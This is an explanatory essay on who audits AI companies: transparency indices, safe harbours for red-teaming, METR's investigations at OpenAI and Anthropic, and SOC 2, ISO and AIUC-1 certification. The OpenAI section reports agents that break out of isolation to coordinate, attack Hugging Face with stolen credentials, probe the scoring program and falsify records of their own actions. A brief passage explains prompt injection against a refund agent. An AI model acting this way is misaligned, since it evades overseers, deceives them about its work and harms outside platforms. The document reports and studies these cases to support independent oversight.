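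The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The seven companies that submitted reports averaged about 54 points, compared with 25 for the six that did not. Companies willing to report may have more to disclose, and Anthropic, which submitted no report, still outscored OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and received no score. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

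A company could earn points for each thorough and honest test it publishes, even if the tests show that its model is dangerous, so a high score is not evidence of safety.

### Testing without permission

The researchers who scored those six companies and the Cornell students who searched employers' websites for bias audits did not need consent from the organizations they examined. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's diesel emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. But a driver has the car, while the user of a commercial chatbot depends on an account that the company can close.

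Uninvited researchers have only black-box access, so they could run the 300 conversations with the phone company's chatbot but could not read the company's logs or interview its staff. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Uninvited testing can also do harm. If the chatbot passes cases of self-harm to human staff, 300 invented cases could delay help for a real teenager, so the researchers would need a way to test the hand-off without overloading the staff.

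Researchers who test a model's safeguards may break its terms of use, and the company could then sue them or close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes two voluntary commitments by companies. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against good-faith, public-interest research if the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for doing such research. The paper criticises Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time for letting the companies themselves decide what counted as good faith, which would allow a company embarrassed by a study to decide whether its critics deserved protection.

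A researcher checking whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon may send exactly the same messages as a person who wants the weapon, which makes it hard for companies to tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues therefore support targeted safe harbours that depend on the auditor following best practice and leave no gap in liability for harm. A university could help by registering research accounts in advance and vouching for the people who use them. Someone outside the company would still need to settle disputes.

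A recent case shows how enforcement can go wrong, although it did not involve an audit of AI. In October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who said he was using its services to study the software in his own Samsung television. OpenAI cited "cyber abuse", and he lost access to about $500 in credit. It restored the account 11 days later and apologised, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). An OpenAI researcher had already said publicly that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary is hard to draw. A doctoral student might have waited longer than this researcher, who was well known and whose complaint spread widely.

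The transparency index partly shows how companies have responded to the safe-harbour proposals, because one of its seven indicators on monitoring after release covers safe harbour. IBM scored all seven, so it had disclosed a policy, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored none. A company can meet the safe-harbour indicator by disclosing a policy, even if the policy isn't generous. Five companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits to use their models, which makes studies cheaper but doesn't protect researchers whose findings the company dislikes.

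### Keeping a standard going

Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark", but it entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, about three and a half years after its release. Volunteers now fix serious bugs when they have time. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on the public leaderboards, so HELM's old scores are of little use for choosing between current models. The software remains available, but parts of it may stop working as companies retire models or change how outside programs connect to them.

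Universities are poorly set up for this kind of work. Academics build careers on new findings, and few become professors by maintaining old software. The work also takes a lot of money and time. HELM's first round required $38,001 in fees for commercial models, about 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips, and the time of its 50 authors. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year. AI agents may reduce some of the labour. For the six companies without their own reports, the index's agent found relevant material that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed material that people had found on an average of eight. It also returned irrelevant documents that looked convincing, so experts had to check its work.

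Industry money can pay for the upkeep of tests, but it makes them somewhat less independent. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) ranked models in collaboration with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first overall and on six of the seven tests. A specialist in Arabic might well deserve that result, but readers have good reason to want it checked. The summary site 4o4-ai reports that another HELM ranking, for long documents, was produced with the luxury-goods group LVMH, using money from Stanford's programme for industrial affiliates. LVMH mainly buys AI, so it has less interest in which model wins.

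Companies can also distort a ranking without paying for it. Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project at Berkeley, ranks models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found an undisclosed policy that let a few developers test many versions privately and release only the best. If a developer picks the top scorer from ten equally good versions, luck alone raises the expected score by about 1.5 standard errors.

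Open methods are the best protection universities offer against such problems. HELM Arabic published every question and answer along with the code. In June 2026 it reported a bug that had withheld the accompanying passage from models on some reading questions, and it published corrected scores. A secret government test could contain the same mistake for years without outsiders noticing. But published questions can end up in a model's training data, and no company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

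California includes academic institutions among AI auditors. To run a standing inspection service, a university would need more than a research group with a three-year grant. It would need permanent engineers and investigators whose jobs do not depend on publishing papers, and a budget that the inspected companies cannot cut. It would also need a private set of test questions, which it would replace regularly, publishing the old ones so that others could check them. To examine more than outsiders can see, it would need secure premises and either contracts or legal powers that give it access to companies' records.

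Staff would need rules about moving between the service and the industry. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the 2025 index, joined Google, one of the companies it scored, in October 2025. The paper discloses this and says the team had finalised the scores beforehand. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for moves in either direction. A university could write this into its contracts, but it might then struggle to recruit because AI companies pay far more.

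Confidentiality would probably cause the most trouble inside the university. Academics expect to publish what they find, while a company opening its internal records will want to keep some of them secret. Before the inspection, the two sides would have to agree on which facts the company may remove from the public report. The university would have to keep the right to publish its conclusion even if the company objects.

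## Standards written by civil-society groups and non-profit evaluators

METR, a non-profit evaluator, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI systems. It has no legal right to enter a company, so it has had to negotiate with AI companies over what they may keep secret. Each agreement sets what METR's staff may see and publish. Other civil-society groups write general rules for audits, or grade companies on public evidence without asking permission.

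### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had got in. Some tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's makers had not intended. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

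On 28 July, METR published its view of how outsiders should investigate misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log such misbehaviour and open the most serious cases to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. OpenAI agreed to an investigation the next day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark encouraged the misbehaviour. The first six closely follow METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the last. The agreement left out three other topics from the proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances,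 and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. Anyone trying to judge whether such an incident could happen again would need answers on these omitted topics at least as much as the published ones.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The end date makes sense for the attack on Hugging Face, which stopped then, but the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems in the following days, and METR could not examine that later activity.

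Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the work. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. An investigator cannot tell from transcripts picked this way how common the behaviour was. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

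They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible, or search the company's systems themselves.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications.

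OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the public report notes it.

### The $400,000 in credits

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 in free credits for this. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), an article about the state's plan to certify private verifiers, presented the credits as a problem for METR's independence. METR replies in its report that it took no payment and that its standing policy allows free credits.

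The sum is weak grounds for suspicion. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could have paid the bill with less than 1% of that. METR would have found it harder to do without OpenAI's other help. During the investigation, OpenAI raised METR's usage limit for the model tenfold, to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, and switched off filters that had been blocking work on hacking. A company could slow down an investigation by refusing either request, even if it withheld no documents.

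The choice of model is more worrying, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. METR noticed no specific case of lying but could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

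The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the work by METR and Redwood with informing the company's own analysis. METR did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so the credit does not imply an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

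### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its next large review, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI, a company's models could improve faster than anyone can check their safety. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but again accepted free use of the company's models.

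METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

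METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI has added about four-fifths of the old pace, and Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, AI has added about a third of the old pace. Readers need the underlying evidence to choose between these figures, and most of it is missing.

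In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern about algorithms, since a competitor could learn which methods work. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottleneck, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to take one of the most alarming findings on trust. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary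 to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so before METR had reached a conclusion, and an evaluator working by invitation cannot require a company to let it finish.

Even so, METR's access revealed something the public could not have found out. In August, Anthropic had stated publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

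Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

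### Who controls the final text

METR's terms differ between reviews, even at the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines another part of the August document and was written for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic stop publication altogether.

| METR review, 2026 | Main evidence | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
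|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident (August) | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, talks with nine researchers | Could redact non-public information | Most direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and some figures |
| Anthropic, misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact anything or veto publication | Nothing |
| Anthropic, acceleration (November) | Eleven weeks of access to internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

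Anthropic removed nothing from the review it had the most power over, probably because that review contained few secrets, so how much a company redacts is a poor measure of its openness. A veto is more harmful than a redaction because the public may never learn of it. If a company vetoes one review and permits three others, the public sees only the three. In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew that something important was missing.

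Evaluators could resist bad terms more easily if they all asked for the same conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has proposed minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from looking for the most accommodating auditor. Neither proposal can stop a company from hiring an evaluator who ignores the conditions, unless customers or governments disregard the resulting report.

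Companies are also writing their own conditions for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and set out what it expects of evaluators, including expertise and a ban on holding shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, which keeps the authority to require some redactions. The requirements for evaluators are sensible, but the company being inspected still chooses its inspectors and can redact some of their findings.

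### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a leading developer deserves, since two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Miles Brundage, the corresponding author, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes this kind of auditing.

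At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for all frontier AI.

Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. The auditor takes still less for granted at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important. For example, an auditor who asks whether a developer trained its model on the questions used to test it may have to accept a written answer at a low level, but at AAL-4 would need a way to detect a false one. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at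 AAL-3 or AAL-4, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and trial audits to make them possible.

METR did not assign a level to either of its large reviews. The OpenAI investigation looks closest to AAL-1, since METR depended on OpenAI to produce the transcripts and attest that it had not redacted them. METR's access at Anthropic was closer to AAL-2, but that review addressed one question about research speed, and AAL-2 calls for a broader look at the company's risks.

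Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge, which would have let METR follow OpenAI's agents past 13 July. They want the full, unredacted report to go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Anthropic could then have kept its algorithms from competitors while someone outside the company checked METR's reasoning.

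The levels cover a wider range of harms than METR does. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction or the facilitation of self-harm. The model behind the phone company's chatbot could cause harm of the last kind.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready to audit the most serious risks. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and was one of the OpenAI investigators, but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour because training taught it to pass such tests. Even with complete access to the company,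 an auditor might not know what to conclude.

This is a strong objection to issuing certificates, but a weaker one to letting auditors inspect companies. An auditor can already check many ordinary facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it described or restricted access to a model as promised. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that researchers can work out better methods together. Six weeks after the essay appeared, her employer had to ask the public to rely on its judgement about evidence that Anthropic would not release.

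### Grading companies from outside

A group that asks for no special access does not have to accept redactions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts give companies letter grades. The experts can grade a company even if it refuses to give METR access.

Grading safety takes more judgement than answering the narrow factual questions in Stanford's transparency index, and the ranking can depend on how much weight the graders give each kind of harm. Suppose one company earns a B for preventing catastrophes and a D for protecting ordinary users, while another earns a C and a B in the same categories. On the usual scale, where a B is worth 3 points, a C 2 and a D 1, equal weights put the second company ahead by 2.5 to 2.0. If catastrophes count for 80% of the grade, the first company leads by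 2.6 to 2.2. Neither weighting is wrong, but because the group that writes the scorecard chooses the weights, it should publish the separate grades as well as the overall one.

Outside graders are also limited to public information. In August 2026, a grader could have read Anthropic's statement that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two, but could not have known that the company's private version of the statement was worded less confidently. Companies that publish little are even harder to judge. A low grade may reflect bad practices or just poor disclosure, and the difference would matter to parents choosing a chatbot for a teenager.

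### Why companies listen

Companies have adopted standards from non-profits without any law requiring it. METR helped develop the idea that a developer should decide in advance which safeguards it will add when its models reach particular levels of capability. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and other companies have since published safety policies of this general kind. But each company writes its own policy and can change it.

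Reputation and publicity give these groups much of their influence. A developer that turns away a well-known evaluator may have to explain why to reporters and legislators. Scripps News ran an Associated Press story on METR's findings about Anthropic the day they came out (*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). When METR and OpenAI published their reports on the July incident, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had restricted the dates METR could examine. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the incident to the US Senate.

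Public promises add to this pressure. In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Critics can hold the companies to that pledge, but each company still chooses its evaluator and sets the terms.

METR has also raised roughly $71 million, about seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre, though it may spend the money over several years.

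### What limits them

METR acknowledges that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises redactions. So far, criticism has not always had that effect. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks. This is encouraging, but it involves a single company that had reasons to appear open. A developer with more to hide might never have invited METR.

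Outsiders also have trouble making sure a company fixes what they find. METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and reported weaknesses in October. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems. METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

The people involved often know each other. Three METR employees co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, a standard that could be applied to their own employer. Ryan Greenblatt joined the OpenAI investigation from Redwood, and METR now lists him as staff. One member of the team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

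METR has responded to doubts about its independence by adopting a conflict-of-interest policy and refusing money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include foundations such as Pew and Packard, philanthropic funds, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. These measures protect METR fairly well from the companies' influence, but less well from shared assumptions, since people who join or fund an organisation that studies loss of control probably already think the danger is serious. Some evidence suggests that METR does not simply find what it expects. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3.

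Shared assumptions have a larger effect on which questions a group asks. METR plans to spend its new funding on subjects such as autonomous AI, self-improvement and the monitoring of agents. The phone company would not learn from this work whether its chatbot handles a distressed teenager well. METR is open about its focus, and Brundage and colleagues argue that individual audits can specialise as long as auditors together cover all the important risks. But no one assigns auditors to the risks that are left over. A children's charity could write a good standard for the chatbot, but it would then have to find donors to pay for the inspection and persuade the company to hand over its logs.

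## Standards written by professional and technical bodies

Accountants are usually invited to inspect a company, whereas a charity has to persuade a phone company to open its logs. Business customers want a signed report before they trust a supplier with their data, so accountants already examine cloud providers and payroll processors. Accountants' professional bodies and the international committees that write technical standards, which both set rules for thousands of inspectors they don't employ, are now extending this work to AI.

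### Drafts, comments and votes

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) is revising the criteria for SOC 2, its framework for examining a company's controls over its information systems. It opened a working group's draft to public comment in October 2026. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though firms may adopt them early. In November, the AICPA released a second draft, on how a company should describe its system in the report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

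The October draft has new "points of focus" on AI, including model monitoring, prompt manipulation and "data poisoning" (corrupting the data a model learns from). A point of focus is guidance on applying a criterion, and a company can satisfy the criterion without addressing every point. The start date is fourteen months after the draft, and the phone company could replace the model behind its chatbot several times in that period.

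The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, one per country. Each nominates experts, many of them from industry, to the committee that drafts a standard. The national bodies then vote on the draft, with one vote each. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years, and the committee reviews the finished standard at least every five years. That pace is very slow for AI, but the voting rules make it hard for one company to push through a change that suits only itself.

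ISO and the AICPA differ most in what they can do when someone breaks the rules. ISO does not issue certificates and has no power over a company that falls short, so the company risks only losing its certificate. The AICPA can expel members who violate its code of conduct, and the state boards that license accountants can take away their right to practise.

### Process, opinion and measurement

The best-known AI standard from ISO and its sister organisation, the IEC, is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's "management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to run its AI work. To earn a certificate, the phone company would adopt an AI policy, put named people in charge, assess the chatbot's risks and its effects on users, audit itself, and correct what went wrong. An outside certifier would check the records and interview staff, following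 separate rules that ISO (2025) published for certifiers.

The company largely decides how much risk is acceptable. It could find that its chatbot mishandles 2% of self-harm disclosures and record that managers consider this tolerable for now, and its management system could still conform. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of an organisation with excellent documentation that deploys a biased hiring model. A management-system audit will not catch the bias. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits of AI systems and so competes with these certificates, but the point is correct. The certificate still has some value, because an auditor who asked for the staff rota might find that nobody reads the chatbot's alerts at weekends, which the 300 trial conversations would not reveal.

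Accountants use a different kind of standard. ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, governs assurance on anything other than historical financial information. It sets out how an independent practitioner gets from evidence to an opinion that other people can rely on, but it has no requirements for AI. The AICPA has a close American equivalent.

Brown describes five roles in such an engagement. The phone company, which owns the chatbot, is the "responsible party". A testing laboratory could be the "measurer", running the trial conversations. The "engaging party" commissions the work, and might be the company or a regulator. The accountant is the "practitioner", and the parents and business customers who read the report are its "intended users". Because these roles are separate, the accountant can rely on someone else's technical skill but is still responsible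 for the conclusion.

The practitioner also needs suitable criteria, which ISAE 3000 defines as relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The chatbot is safe for teenagers" does not meet this requirement because two honest accountants could interpret it differently. They could both use a published procedure to check whether the chatbot offers a human contact and a crisis line in at least 99% of conversations in which a user discloses an intention to self-harm. ISAE 3000 does not determine whether 99% is good enough.

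The wording of the opinion depends on how much work the accountant has done, and a parent might easily miss the difference. With "reasonable assurance", the accountant states a positive opinion, for instance that the company's 99% claim is fairly stated. With "limited assurance", the accountant states only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was materially wrong.

Accountants developed these ideas for subjects such as balance sheets, whose figures are the same each time someone reads them. A chatbot's answers vary, and Brown lists the number of runs an auditor needs as an unsettled question. Once someone has chosen a maximum failure rate, the number is easy to calculate. A maximum of about 1% requires 300 conversations without a failure, and a maximum of 0.1% requires about 3,000. But ISAE 3000 does not tell the accountant which rate a reader would consider material.

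The European Union has already tried using a professional assurance standard on a large scale. Its Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation algorithms. The European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the large accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because they had hardly any criteria to apply, and each firm had to develop its own from the text of the law. BABL AI had lobbied for ISAE 3000, so Brown's admission of this difficulty is more persuasive than the claim that the framework worked.

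Technical standards could supply some of the missing criteria. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, explains how to measure a model's accuracy at sorting items into categories, such as messages that show distress and messages that don't. It does not include a collection of teenagers' messages or a pass mark. ISO, the IEC and European standards bodies are developing more standards, but Brown expects the work to take time. An accountant who examines the chatbot today therefore has to write the criteria or borrow them from someone who produces them faster than ISO does.

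### SOC 2 joined to AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, and includes quarterly retesting of the agent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a promising step. Desai runs Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to audit against AIUC-1, and so has an interest in its success.

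Suppose the phone company upgrades its chatbot to an agent that can block a lost phone, issue refunds and move a customer to a new plan. The company then buys both halves of the offering.

For the SOC 2 half, an accountant examines the controls around the agent, such as who can change its instructions and whether former employees can still read customers' conversations. Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes the result as independent assurance that controls over customer data are suitably designed and operating effectively. A "Type 1" report covers only the controls' design on one date, while the fuller "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs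 should know* explains that the report is an accountant's opinion and not a certificate, although some companies advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a customer might paste in a message that tricks the agent into refunding a stranger's bill. The AICPA's draft points of focus would bring SOC 2 closer to covering such risks, but firms that wait would not see the change before the end of 2027.

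AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in a company's policies and safeguards, then help the company close them. AIUC then runs technical tests, attacking the company's AI agent with prompt injections and trying to make it leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, an accredited auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

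| Part of the offering | What it establishes | What a buyer could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 examination | The company has suitable controls over its systems and, in a Type 2 report, they worked during the period examined | The agent gives safe answers |
| AIUC-1 controls audit | An auditor found evidence of the required safeguards for a named agent | All of the company's AI products have the same safeguards |
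| AIUC-1 technical tests | The named agent met AIUC's requirements in a set of tests on a particular date | The agent has no serious faults, or the company still runs the version that AIUC tested |

The accounting firm KPMG put one of its own agents, aIQ Capture, through AIUC-1 certification in 2026. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 technical tests, on subjects including hallucinations, content safety and prompt injection, but does not give the number of failures. Passing 900 tests would rule out a failure rate above about 0.3% only if the tests were independent and all of one kind. If only 100 of them concerned prompt injection, such attacks could still succeed almost 3% of the time, even if the agent had passed every test.

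Quarterly retesting improves on an annual audit because companies update their agents often. If a company releases a bad update at a random point in the quarter, customers are exposed to it for six or seven weeks on average before AIUC tests again. The retest may also miss the problem. If the update causes the agent to mishandle 2% of self-harm disclosures and the retest includes 50 of them, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

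A certificate's scope could mislead buyers more easily. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which of its products to submit. The phone company could certify an agent that only processes refunds, leave out the one that talks to teenagers, and truthfully tell customers that it holds an AIUC-1 certificate. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. Unlike a business with a security department, a parent choosing a phone contract can't follow this advice. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, where judgement matters most.

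Desai argues that when a firm has helped design the controls it reviews, its objectivity deserves scrutiny. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and does not advise its clients. But AIUC says that under its AIUC-1 standard it helps a company fix its safeguards and then tests them. AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it.

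AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This is a fair point, but only for losses that AIUC has to pay for. If an agent leaks a bank's customer data, AIUC pays only if the bank's supplier has a policy. It also pays nothing if the harm falls on a teenager whose family never makes a claim. The insurance should therefore make AIUC most careful about accidents that are expensive for businesses.

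The people who shape AIUC-1 have similar concerns. KPMG announced that it would join the consortium behind the standard. The consortium has more than 250 members, mainly heads of security at large companies. They know what a data breach costs, but few are likely to know how a distressed fourteen-year-old writes, so the phone company would still need a separate test of the kind described earlier, with criteria from counsellors.

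### Who may call themselves an AI auditor

Desai notes that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an independent assessor. Several organisations would like to provide the answer.

ISACA, an association of information-technology auditors, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). Candidates must already hold ISACA's own CISA, the internal auditors' CIA, or the accountants' CPA. The exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques, according to Data Centre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*. The entry rule means holders know how to gather evidence and write a report. It also excludes machine-learning engineers and child psychologists who have never worked as auditors, though they might spot failures that an accountant would miss. ISACA can investigate and discipline holders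 who break its code of ethics.

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors started with people who already examine algorithms. According to Brown, in 2026 it was still developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training. Until it finishes them, a client with a complaint about a member has no settled rules to cite. The British government has also convened a group to lay the foundations of an AI assurance profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework.

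None of these organisations can stop a bad auditor from working. Only licensed accounting firms may issue a SOC 2 report, so an accountant who loses a licence loses that business. Auditing a chatbot requires no licence, so an AI auditor expelled from ISACA could offer the same service the next day, and clients looking for an easy pass might still hire them. A legal register would close this gap. As of July 2026, SB 813 called for procedures to suspend or remove registered AI auditors for conflicts of interest, material misrepresentations or poor documentation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill also reserved a seat on the state commission for the president of California's accountancy board.

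### What discipline can reach

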